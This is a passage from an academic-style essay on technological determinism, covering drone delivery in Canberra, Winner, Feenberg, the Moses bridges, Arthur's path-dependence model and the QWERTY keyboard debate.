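The evidence for the claim that determinism makes people passive is mixed. The most detailed case is Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) covers Wing's trial in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra, from July 2018 to February 2019. Drones carried coffee, snacks and other small goods over about 4,000 residents, of whom only 164 could place orders.

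Wing wrote in its publicity that the question was no longer whether drones would be part of the future but how to manage a future that was already here. Zenz and Powles found similar language among local officials. A government discussion paper of October 2017 described drone delivery as "now emerging as a serious business model" and noted that other jurisdictions were starting to consider it. Zenz and Powles interpret this as government adopting the company's story that drones were inevitable.

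The officials may have had a simpler motive. The same paper mentions the direct economic benefits of Wing's investment and the city's reputation for innovation, which a government might want whether or not it thought drones were inevitable. Zenz and Powles acknowledge that nobody made the claim explicitly. They infer it from statements that drones were necessary, desirable or already present.

The residents resisted successfully despite the talk of inevitability. They formed a group called Bonython Against Drones and used freedom-of-information requests to obtain 1,119 pages of government documents. Their complaints led to a parliamentary inquiry in 2019 and to changes in regulation, and Wing left Canberra in 2023.

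Canberra shows that a community can refuse a technology, which counts against any claim that delivery drones were bound to spread there. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will become common worldwide, because the refusal succeeded in one city. In 2021 more than half of Wing's 100,000 deliveries were in Logan, Queensland, and the company was also operating in other countries.

Zachary's main example also fits the passivity argument poorly. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture, "AI could wipe out the working class", which Zachary reads as presenting AI as a force that acts on society from outside. But Sanders went on to demand a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health care for everyone, which is hardly resignation. A defender of MacKenzie and Wajcman might answer that these measures help people live with AI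 without changing how companies design it, and that this is the narrowing of attention the two had in mind. That reply is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that determinism may influence what people demand without stopping them from making demands.

Experiments have so far addressed the question only indirectly. ScienceBlog reports a study in which people's beliefs about AI changed when researchers showed them an alternative account of where it was heading. One of the researchers, Granulo, concludes that communicators could change such beliefs by stressing that democratic choices can shape AI's path. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, by contrast, Anil Menon calls Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". In March 2024, he and a colleague told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control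 group no date. Those who expected it soonest were not significantly more alarmed than those who expected it latest.

Menon's experiment, though, varied how near the technology was, not whether anyone could stop it. To test the passivity argument directly, researchers could tell one group that a technology is inevitable and another that its arrival depends on public decisions, then count how many people in each group sign a petition or attend a hearing.

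### Studying the belief

The STS scholar Sally Wyatt thought that her colleagues had been too quick to dismiss an idea that so many people continued to hold. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), she distinguished four kinds of determinism:

- **Justificatory** determinism is a defense of a decision, as when a manager says that new machines leave no choice but to cut jobs.
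- **Descriptive** determinism is the claim that technology develops independently, or causes social change, or both. Scholars usually recognize it in other people's work and reject it.
- **Methodological** determinism is a way of doing research. The analyst begins with the technologies available to a society and works outward from them, much as Heilbroner did.
- **Normative** determinism is the separation of technology from political accountability, which is near to what Bimber meant by the word.

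Wyatt proposed that scholars study determinism as a belief that people hold and use, asking who appeals to it, when, and to what effect. She thought that calling the idea crude or attributing it to false consciousness was not enough, because it helps to place technology "beyond political intervention and control".

When Zachary asks whether Sanders is a victim of false consciousness, he attributes a belief he thinks mistaken to a failure of self-awareness, while presumably attributing his own side's belief to the evidence. Bloor would have objected, because the symmetry principle, with which the field began, requires the same kind of explanation for both beliefs. A sociologist who followed it would also ask why scholars came to believe in social construction and whom that belief suits, and might start with people who organize public consultations for a living.

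Dafoe objects that Wyatt's proposal explains why people make the determinist claim without testing whether the claim is true. A manager might say, for example, that new machines leave no choice but to cut jobs. A researcher following Wyatt might find that the manager said this to quiet the union, and that it worked. But rival firms may already have bought the machines and been selling at prices the company could not match. The researcher would have to check the rivals' prices and the company's order book to find out, and both explanations could be correct.

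## Power, politics and the technical code

Critics on the left agreed with Pinch and Bijker that people shape technology, and they also rejected determinism. But they thought constructivists had paid too little attention to differences in power. Some people shape technology far more than others, and a history of negotiating groups can obscure this. For example, a manager who says that new machines leave no choice is often the person who chooses them, while the union can dispute the claim but has no say in the purchase.

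### Winner's charges

Winner criticized constructivism in a speech to the Society for Philosophy and Technology, which he published in 1993. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he praised constructivists for their empirical rigor and for questioning the arbitrary line between the social and the technical. But he thought the black box they had opened was "still a remarkably hollow one".

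Langdon Winner's plainest charge was that constructivists neglect consequences. In his view, they show that a machine was socially constructed but don't ask how it affected the people who had to live with it. This is a fair criticism of the bicycle study, which ends when the design settles, but less fair to Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp, which examined how the bargain over brightness affected offices in the 1970s.

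Winner also objected to the idea of a "relevant" group, because a history built around the participants tends to leave out people whose lives a technology changed but who never had a chance to influence it. Pinch and Bijker had a partial answer. *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, STS Infrastructures' notes on their reply to an earlier critic, lists people who suffer from an artifact among its relevant groups. This helps only if the historian can find them, as with the villagers who threw stones at cyclists, who are in the record because a cyclist complained.

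Winner also suspected that technical change has deeper dynamics that the dealings of particular groups don't reveal, such as the drift and reverse adaptation he had described in 1977. A researcher who records only what each group wanted will miss a process that none of them wanted. This charge is the hardest to assess because Winner would need a way to detect such a process without assuming from the start that it exists, a problem Ellul also faced.

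The last charge is against the constructivists' moral neutrality. They decline to say whose interests are legitimate, which Winner thought "amounts to a political stance" in favor of things as they are. Bijker had answered a similar accusation in 1990 with a remark attributed to Voltaire, that the death of God does not mean everything is allowed, only that some things are forbidden for other reasons. He is right that a scholar can likewise explain winners and losers symmetrically and still argue that the wrong side won. He wanted colleagues to use their studies against the powerful, but he admitted that few had written with that explicit aim.

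### What groups are able to do

Stewart Russell, the critic whom Pinch and Bijker had answered, had moved from science and engineering into the study of technology. In a 1986 article he argued that an explanation must show both what groups think about an artifact and "what they are able to do about it". Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman quote the passage in *The Social Construction of Technology*.

Russell's own research shows why this matters. *The Politics of Innovation for Environmental Sustainability* (2014), an editorial in his memory, describes his doctoral work on combined heat and power, in which power stations supply their waste heat to nearby buildings. Britain made little use of it between the 1920s and the mid-1970s. To explain why, Russell studied both the people who wanted such schemes and the established interests that could frustrate them.

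Pinch and Bijker's model of variation and selection has trouble with such cases. Russell objected that it considers only variants that somebody actually produced. Pinch and Bijker replied, in a passage that STS Infrastructures transcribes, that the model can handle entirely new departures "provided there is a social group who define some particular problem". This is a large concession, because if tenants who would gain from cheap heat never organize, there is no such group, and the model leaves the missing heating network out of the history. Pinch and Bijker also defended their brief treatment of Marxist studies of work by arguing that these had not yet shown how society shapes the content of technology. Yet the historian David Noble had tried to show this in a 1984 book on machine tools.

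Klein and Kleinman proposed to repair the approach with an account of social structure, the formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others. Bijker looked for relevant groups by asking a few participants to name others, and so on until no new names came up, but participants may not name people the rules kept out. Bijker noted in passing, for instance, that nobody had informed the public about the lamp agreement. This mattered, Klein and Kleinman explain, because a few large companies can organize far more easily than millions of scattered customers, and these companies controlled who came to the meeting.

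Rules can also shape a design without any bargaining. In 1962, for example, Soviet units in Cuba arranged their missiles in the trapezoid their manuals prescribed, and American analysts recognized the pattern in aerial photographs.

Bijker refused to use power as an explanation, and thought its distribution was one of the things a historian should explain. General Electric had to accept a lamp it had not planned, but the electricity companies could not keep fluorescent lighting off the market, so it was not obvious which side was more powerful. He has a point, because saying that a group won because it was powerful explains nothing if the only sign of its power is that it won. But a historian can often assess power before looking at the result. The lamp makers knew that they could not promote lighting without the electricity companies, and that dependence helps to explain why they gave way.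 By 1996 Pinch had granted that critics who thought the approach neglected power and structure "have a point", though he did not think it had to neglect them.

Social structure also weakens the case for contingency. Constructivists inferred that, because the balance among groups could have been different, another design could have won. But if large companies usually beat scattered customers, that balance is not random, and hundreds of negotiations may all favor the same side. A left-wing critic of constructivism can therefore conclude that technology has a long-run direction, although one that comes from society.

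### Robert Moses's bridges

Thirteen years before he attacked the constructivists, Winner gave his own account of how technology and power are connected. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) claimed that people can settle a political dispute by building something in a particular way, and that some technologies require, or strongly favor, a particular political order.

Winner's famous example of the first claim is a set of about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly ordered them low to block twelve-foot buses. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, while poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transit, could not easily get there. Moses also vetoed a railroad extension to the beach. Winner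 took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged Winner's account. In *Do Politics have Artefacts* (1999), he called the story "counterfactual" and treated it as a parable that scholars had retold for years. He disputed the use of the parable as much as its facts. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to critics in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*, he denied that he had set out to disprove Winner.

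The story is open to doubt because the early American parkways were for recreation and their rules already excluded trucks and buses, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, traces the story in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017) to Moses's associate Sidney Shapiro, who told it to Caro. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, Campanella compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet.

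This is to be expected if Shapiro told the truth, and the ban on buses does not rule out his account, since a later government can repeal a ban much more easily than it can raise a bridge. But the height of the bridges cannot establish a motive. Low bridges are also cheaper to build, and the main evidence about what Moses wanted is still one associate's memory. The story is probably better founded than Joerges's word "counterfactual" suggests, but less certain than Winner made it sound.

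*The Public Thing*, a philosophical article, accepts Joerges's correction but keeps the story's moral, because artifacts can have political consequences whether or not anyone intended them. That is true, but the story was memorable because the consequences were said to be intended.

Winner had a better example of intention. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines at his reaper factory in Chicago, at a cost of about $500,000. He was fighting the iron molders' union and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone. The case shows that owners don't adopt machines only for efficiency. It also fits the view that inefficient machines rarely last, since McCormick gave his up once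 he had got what he wanted.

No one seems to have meant any harm by the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cut harvesting costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but only large growers could afford its price of more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner blamed a long pattern in which public agricultural research favored large farms. A determinist could use the same figures to support the impact thesis, since the machine changed who could stay in business.

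### Do some machines need a boss?

Winner's other claim is closer to determinism. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that workers who took over a cotton mill would still have to keep fixed hours and obey someone, because the steam engine sets the pace whoever owns it. Winner distinguishes two versions of this kind of argument. A technology may *require* a social arrangement, as a car requires wheels, or only be *strongly compatible* with one, as advocates say solar power is with local democracy. He also asks whether the arrangement is internal to the system, like discipline in the mill, or extends to the society around it.

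These distinctions make the claims easier to test. The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest case of an internal requirement, since any state that keeps such weapons, democratic or dictatorial, needs a strict chain of command around them. External requirements are harder to find. The environmentalist Denis Hayes feared that safe reliance on nuclear power "may be possible only in a totalitarian state", but France has continued to hold elections while drawing most of its electricity from nuclear plants for decades.

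Most cases are less clear than the bomb. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railroads needed large managerial hierarchies because small family firms could not coordinate trains, repairs and staff over long distances. Winner accepts that central management suits large systems but leaves open whether they require it. The answer depends partly on what "require" means. A railroad run by its workers might carry passengers safely and still lose them to a faster rival. In that case, competition would enforce the hierarchy even though the engineering did not require it.

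### How interests become standards

Feenberg tried to combine the constructivists' attention to design with the left's attention to power. He drew on Marx and on Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School who denied that technical reason is neutral. His central concept is the **technical code**, which *Critical Constructivism* uses to describe where social and technical requirements meet. A code is a rule for what counts as a proper machine of a given kind. It expresses a social demand in technical language, so an engineer can follow it without knowing that anyone made the demand.

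A code can favor one group even if nobody involved is prejudiced, which Feenberg calls **formal bias**. A high curb works well for people who can walk, and the engineer who specified it probably had nothing against wheelchair users. Each decision may be reasonable by the profession's standards, but those standards come from a time when the people they exclude had no say. Unlike what Moses allegedly did, formal bias can't be removed by exposing a bad motive.

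To explain how interests get built into hardware, Feenberg distinguished two aspects of all technical work. **Primary instrumentalization** takes something out of its surroundings and reduces it to its useful properties, as when loggers fell a tree and strip off its branches and bark. **Secondary instrumentalization** fits the result into a social world and gives it a meaning, as when builders' needs and legal standards determine how wide and thick a board must be to count as lumber.

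Many readers took these two aspects for successive stages, with pure technique first and society afterward. Feenberg meant that they happen together, since the building trade's requirements influence which trees loggers cut. In 2017 he renamed them causal and cultural functionalization to prevent this misreading. If he is right, historians will not find a time when a machine was purely technical. But the two aspects can still vary separately, since a change in building rules can alter the size of a board without changing the strength of pine.

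### Steamboat boilers

Feenberg's best example of a technical code is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, boilers on American steamboats often exploded, killing thousands of people. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate the causes. Owners objected to the cost of safer boilers, passengers kept buying tickets, and Congress was reluctant to interfere with private property. A law passed in 1838 had little effect, so in 1852 Congress passed a stricter one requiring regular inspections, pressure tests and licensed engineers. Professional societies later wrote detailed standards for boiler construction.

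A little arithmetic shows where the social choice enters. For a cylindrical boiler, the thickness of the wall is roughly

*t* = *F* × *p* × *r* / *s*

where *p* is the steam pressure, *r* the radius of the boiler, *s* the stress at which the metal breaks, and *F* the safety factor. Take a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, a radius of 20 inches, and iron that breaks at 50,000 pounds per square inch. With *F* equal to 1, the wall is 0.04 inches thick and on the point of bursting. With *F* equal to 5, it is 0.2 inches thick.

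Physics relates the other quantities but does not determine *F*, the safety margin. Engineers can estimate how much margin they need for rust, flaws and careless firemen, but they cannot calculate how many deaths would justify a heavier boiler. Owners and legislators fought over that question for decades.

Once the standard had settled, people stopped seeing the extra iron as a concession to passengers and came to see it as part of what a boiler is. Feenberg uses the case to argue that regulation does not always sacrifice efficiency, because efficiency depends on what one is trying to make, and a boiler likely to kill the crew no longer counts as a cheap boiler. The argument is persuasive, but thick plates still cost more than thin ones after everybody has stopped counting the difference, and a country that tolerated explosions could still build cheaper boats.

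The code changed how people built high-pressure boilers but left the broader course of steam technology much as it was. Engineers went on raising steam pressures through the rest of the century because high-pressure engines could do more work with the same coal.

### Noble's machine tools

Noble studied the automation of machine tools, which cut metal parts, in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers developed two methods. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, programmers turned a drawing of the part into numerical instructions, usually in an office away from the shop floor. Winner reports Noble's finding that the two systems had similar basic components but very different consequences for the struggle between managers and workers.

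Numerical control prevailed. Noble argued that managers liked it because they expected it to take control of the work away from machinists, and that the Air Force, which paid for much of its development, had little reason to worry about cost. But the Air Force also wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which a machinist could hardly have produced by hand for a machine to copy. Noble's evidence makes the managers' motive credible but doesn't show that it was decisive.

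The managers did not get all they hoped for. Noble found that companies still needed skilled people beside these expensive machines to catch errors. Later machines carried their own computers, and machinists could program many of them on the shop floor. The choice between the two systems greatly affected the people who did the work, but it had less effect on whether metal cutting would become automatic, because both systems automated it.

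### Who can change a code?

If codes contain past decisions about whose interests count, excluded people can try to reopen those decisions. Feenberg calls this democratic intervention, and thinks it usually begins after a technology is in use and has harmed someone. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the color and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who tested it for them found lead. A chemist understands lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while parents in Flint saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Both understand a word such as "health", so residents can use it to state a grievance that engineers can turn into a specification. Feenberg does not claim that the public is always right, and cites the movement against vaccines as a warning.

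*Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022) argues that this picture trusts reasonable conversation too much. One of its examples is Minitel, a French network of home terminals that the national telephone company distributed so that people could look up phone numbers. Users began to chat anonymously, often about sex, and Feenberg had praised them for turning an information system into a means of human communication. But the company soon adapted, other firms sold chat services over the network, and the company profited steadily, so on this view business absorbed the users' rebellion.

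The chapter's preferred alternative comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to keep conflict going between opponents who recognize each other as legitimate. For technology, that would mean giving all contenders equal resources and allowing repeated rounds of innovation. A serious difficulty, acknowledged in the chapter, is that a large company can usually outlast a small group of protesters.

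Feenberg answers related complaints in *Critical Constructivism*, though he does not name his critics. He says that a new design often serves both sides of a technical dispute, as the electric car serves environmentalists and commuters. Disputes seldom end in total victory, or in a compromise that leaves everybody a little unhappy. He adds that protesters may have to force the conversation to start, and that capitalism puts real obstacles in its way. This answers the charge of naivety fairly well, but it does not resolve the problem that a technical code can change without much change in who writes the next one. Minitel's users changed what the network was for, but the company still decided how to make money from it.

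### One origin for many designs

Feenberg also makes a long-run argument based on **operational autonomy**, his term for managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the workers and neighbors who live with the results. Managers tend to choose machines that preserve this freedom, which then lets them choose the next machines. Over many such choices, this process could give technology a direction that is not visible in any single design.

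Feenberg argues that Soviet factories resembled capitalist ones because the Soviets borrowed Western machines and management methods instead of developing their own, and the capitalist bias came with them. He is answering the objection that the Soviet Union abolished capitalists and still built factories with bosses, assembly lines and obedient workers, so the machinery seems to have required them. If he is right, the similarity has one historical origin and is weak evidence of what technology requires.

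This reply is partly convincing, because copies are not independent evidence. But a revolutionary government had strong ideological reasons to redesign what it borrowed. If it kept the designs because it needed steel and weapons quickly to keep up with its rivals, competition explains more of the outcome than the technical code does. Feenberg himself gives competition a similar role in his account of capitalism. He follows Marx in holding that the market forces owners to act as they do or go out of business, whatever their personal wishes.

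Worker-managed factories, such as those Winner mentions in Yugoslavia, would be a better test than Soviet ones. If operational autonomy gives technology its direction, these factories should gradually have chosen different machines from those in ordinary companies, especially where they could buy or build either kind. If they chose the same machines to sell at the same price, changing who controls the factory would not have been enough to change its technology.

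## Path dependence and increasing returns

A design can stay fixed even when nobody has the power to impose it. In the early 1980s, while sociologists were developing the idea of closure, the Stanford economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David explained how this can happen. They started from **increasing returns**, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. For instance, engineers improve an aircraft as they learn from flying it. Early choices can then influence later ones, which creates **path dependence**, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small and accidental ones. The process may end in **lock-in**, where no single adopter gains by leaving the prevailing technology.

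Economists had long known that increasing returns caused trouble for their theories. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute recalls that Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 about firms that all had increasing returns. Marshall thought the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm. Arthur solved this by following the market one adopter at a time.

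### Two technologies and a queue

The best-known version of the model is in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete machine. Half the adopters are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Each adopter keeps the old machine until it breaks, then takes whichever technology offers more at that moment and never switches.

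Suppose that R-types value A at 10 and B at 8, that S-types value them the other way round, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everybody. At first, people follow their own tastes. But if six people have adopted A and only one has adopted B, the next S-type can get 8 + 3 = 11 from A and only 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 from B, and so chooses A. In general, S-types abandon their favorite when

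*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters, *b* − *a* is how much more S-types like B to begin with, and *s* is what each earlier adopter adds. Here the right-hand side is 2 / 0.5 = 4, so a lead of five is enough. From then on everybody chooses A, which only increases its lead. The same holds for B if it gets five ahead.

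Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. If people who are indifferent follow their own taste, one technology gets five ahead after 25 adoptions on average, because each adoption raises the expected square of the lead by exactly 1, and a lead of five has a square of 25. One time in sixteen, the first five people are all of the same type and the contest ends after five adoptions.

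So one technology is certain to take the market, and each has an even chance. This happens only under increasing returns; in other cases accidents average out. If adoption makes no difference to a technology's value, people go on following their tastes and the market splits roughly in half. The market also splits if adoption makes a technology *less* attractive, as with hydroelectric power, where builders use up the best dam sites first.

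In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) defines accidents, or "small events", as events outside the observer's knowledge. The observer knows everyone's tastes and payoffs but not when each old machine will break. Every breakdown may have a cause, so the model does not require the world to be random. It shows that someone who knew only the merits of the technologies and what people wanted could not have predicted the winner.

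Accidents decide the outcome when increasing returns are strong and the rivals are closely matched. If 60 percent of arrivals prefer A, the gambler's formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A about an 88 percent chance of winning and the minority's favorite about 12 percent. If each earlier adopter adds only 0.1 instead of 0.5, the lead needed rises from five to 21, and the minority's favorite wins about one time in 5,000. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis on the same kind of process, reports that in simulations, stronger learning effects made the market lock in sooner and made it more likely to lock in an inferior technology.

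### How the worse option wins

In the model so far, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur's 1989 paper also has a case in which one is, at least in the long run. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an economic historian's survey of the subject, reproduces the payoffs. All adopters now have the same tastes:

| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
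| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and takes A. The second also takes A, because its payoff is now slightly above 10 while B's is still 4, nobody having tried it. After ninety adoptions, each sensible for the person making it, people get 19 from A, when they could have got 31 from B if everyone before them had chosen it.

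Everyone in this case is alike, so the order of arrival makes no difference and A wins every time. Contingency and inefficiency are therefore separate, although people often confuse them. Chance decides the winner in the first model, but that winner may be no worse than the loser. In the second model the winner is worse, but it was bound to win given what people could see. A determinist could accept the second result entirely if he gave up the idea that the winning technology must be the best.

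### The keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made these ideas famous through the history of the typewriter keyboard. In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine. Its type sat on bars that struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the machine would then print the same letter repeatedly until someone lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by typing TYPE WRITER from a single row.

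QWERTY was not obviously going to win. The typewriter that used it cost $125, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 of them in the United States. Other makers soon found ways around the jamming problem, some by doing without typebars. Several of their machines had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row contained the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

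David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and which teachers adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. He names three conditions that turned this small lead into lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A keyboard is worth little to an office without typists who know it.
- **Economies of scale.** Every office that bought QWERTY machines made QWERTY more worth learning, and every typist who learned it made the machines more worth buying.
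- **Quasi-irreversibility of investment.** Typists could not easily unlearn a keyboard, while makers could change the keys on a machine quite cheaply.

Typewriter makers adapted their machines to the typists, whose habits came from an older machine with a problem that engineers had since solved. David adds that a keyboard could win merely because buyers expected it to.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". His evidence was the rival keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

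### The typing trials

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the trials and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Lewin (2001) goes through their findings in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a largely admiring review of their work.

The earliest evidence was a 1936 book by Dvorak and his coauthors, which compared typing speeds from four separate experiments. The students differed in age and ability, and there was no control group. Dvorak's students seemed to learn faster, but the difference shrank as typing speeds rose.

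The Navy ran its study in two parts in 1944. The Library of Congress (2023) still repeats the reported result, a rise in production of about 74 percent. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the study cut off part of the sample of QWERTY typists, and they suspected that Dvorak helped run it. He was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, he owned the patent, and he had received at least $130,000 in research money from a Carnegie body. None of this proves bias, but a trial that the inventor may have helped run is weak evidence for such a large effect.

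David left out a 1956 trial that Earle Strong ran for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the federal government. Strong compared retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard with giving typists further training on QWERTY. This is the right comparison because extra training usually improves typing on any keyboard. He found no advantage for Dvorak. He concluded that the government could never recover the cost of switching, and it stayed with QWERTY.

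Later ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak's advantage was 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert reports an estimate of about 10 percent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Both figures are well below the 20 to 40 percent that Apple was advertising when David wrote. QWERTY may be a little worse than the best alternative, but the claim that it is much worse rests on bad experiments.

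The rebuttal is weaker against David's account of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that typewriter sellers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but, as Puffert points out, they gave no evidence that sellers did so when touch typing was new. They also showed that typists on other machines won some of the early speed contests, which refutes the popular story that a single contest made QWERTY the standard. But David had claimed only that the contest helped show that touch typing worked, at a time when schools taught it only for QWERTY.

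### Which mistakes could people have avoided?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, widened the argument in 1995. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree.** An early choice persists, but nobody is worse off for it. The hands of a clock made for Florence cathedral in 1433 ran anticlockwise, and clockmakers had dropped this convention by about 1550. Either direction would have done.
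- **Second-degree.** The outcome turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this when it mattered.
- **Third-degree.** People knew, or could have found out, that a better and feasible alternative existed, and they still failed to take it.

They argued that only the last conflicts with standard economics, and that nobody had documented a real case of it. They doubted that it happens often because an avoidable mistake is also an opportunity for profit. The owner of technology B in the table above could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's result depends on the assumptions that nobody owns either technology and that people either don't know or ignore how the payoffs will change.

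They illustrated this with video recorders. In 1975 Sony launched Betamax, whose paperback-sized cassette held one hour. Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC backed VHS, whose larger cassette held two. The American company RCA wanted a machine that could record whole football games, and within six weeks Matsushita had one that ran for four hours. VHS launched in the United States in 1977 and was outselling Betamax there within months. On this account, VHS won because people wanted longer recordings. That was certainly part of the reason, but Puffert describes other research in which suppliers and dealers increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. The two explanations are compatible, since VHS could have had a real advantage at the start and benefited from increasing returns afterward.

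Puffert's best candidate for an avoidable mistake is the small British coal wagon, which survived until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society about 24 percent a year on the investment. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, the law protected their rights, and no railway would have saved much until most of the old wagons had been replaced. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized the railways and the mines.

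Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that changing the law was costly, so the mistake may not have been worth correcting sooner. This reply shows a weakness in their test, because if every obstacle to a change counts as a cost, almost anything that persists will look efficient.

Efficiency matters little to the dispute about determinism, because an accident can decide which technology prevails whether or not the result is inefficient. Railway gauge is a clearer example of such an accident than the keyboard. Over half the world's railway track has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway with that gauge. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and was copied by other builders. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a broader gauge but don't think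 conversion is worth the expense.

### Would QWERTY win again?

The economist Neil Kay denies that QWERTY was an accident, and titled a 2013 article "Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins". In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), he used elementary probability and computer searches to test stories about the keyboard's origin.

A simple calculation shows how such a test can work. TYPE WRITER uses seven different letters. A random arrangement of the alphabet, with ten letters in the top row, would put all seven there about one time in 5,500, so the salesman's row was probably deliberate.

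Kay's main argument is that QWERTY was a good solution to the problem Sholes actually had. The type bars limited how fast anyone could type on an early machine, so a layout that prevented jams was efficient for the machine and typist together, even if it was awkward for the fingers. Kay adds in *QWERTY and the search for optimality* that one of the keyboard's developers kept using the same principle, a trade secret, to look for further improvements, which is hard to explain if the layout came from aimless tinkering. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still blame David's article for many people's entrenched misconceptions about the design.

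If Kay is right, the keyboard's origin was much less accidental than David suggested. But good engineering in 1873 does not explain why makers whose machines had no typebars adopted QWERTY in the 1890s, or why computers use it. Explaining that still requires trained typists and the cost of retraining them. Kay's "always" is also too strong, because it assumes that the successful early machine would have had typebars that jammed in every rerun, and David names several machines that did not. Kay does make it plausible that lock-in can happen without much accident, when a sensible solution to an early problem stays in use after the problem is gone.

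### Sixty markets in a laboratory

Markets can be rerun in a laboratory, unlike historical events. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan asked people in a laboratory to choose between competing platforms, which become more valuable as others join. The experimenters decided which platform was inferior and how much of a head start it had, so there could be no dispute about which was better. In some runs the inferior platform began as a monopoly. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the finding that in sixty runs, the participants never got stuck on the inferior platform.

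Sixty out of sixty is impressive, because if groups got stuck 5 percent of the time and the runs were independent, that result would occur only about once in twenty-two attempts. Hossain and Morgan concluded that this danger exists more in theorists' minds than in real markets (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

A later test suggests that conclusion was premature. Heggedal and Helland (2012) first repeated the experiment and got the same result, with groups coordinating almost perfectly on the better platform. The result disappeared when they raised the payoffs for failing to coordinate, even though this did not change which platform was better for everyone, which was the safer bet by the usual measure, or the least that a player could be sure of getting. So whether groups escape a bad platform may depend on details of the payoffs that neither theorists nor participants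 would think important.

Neither experiment closely resembles the typewriter case. Participants can switch platforms in the next round, while a typist who switches keyboards has to give up a skill that took months to learn. The experiments test whether people can coordinate once they can see a better option. They provide little evidence about what happens when nobody knows which option is better, or when switching is difficult.

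### Payoffs and meanings

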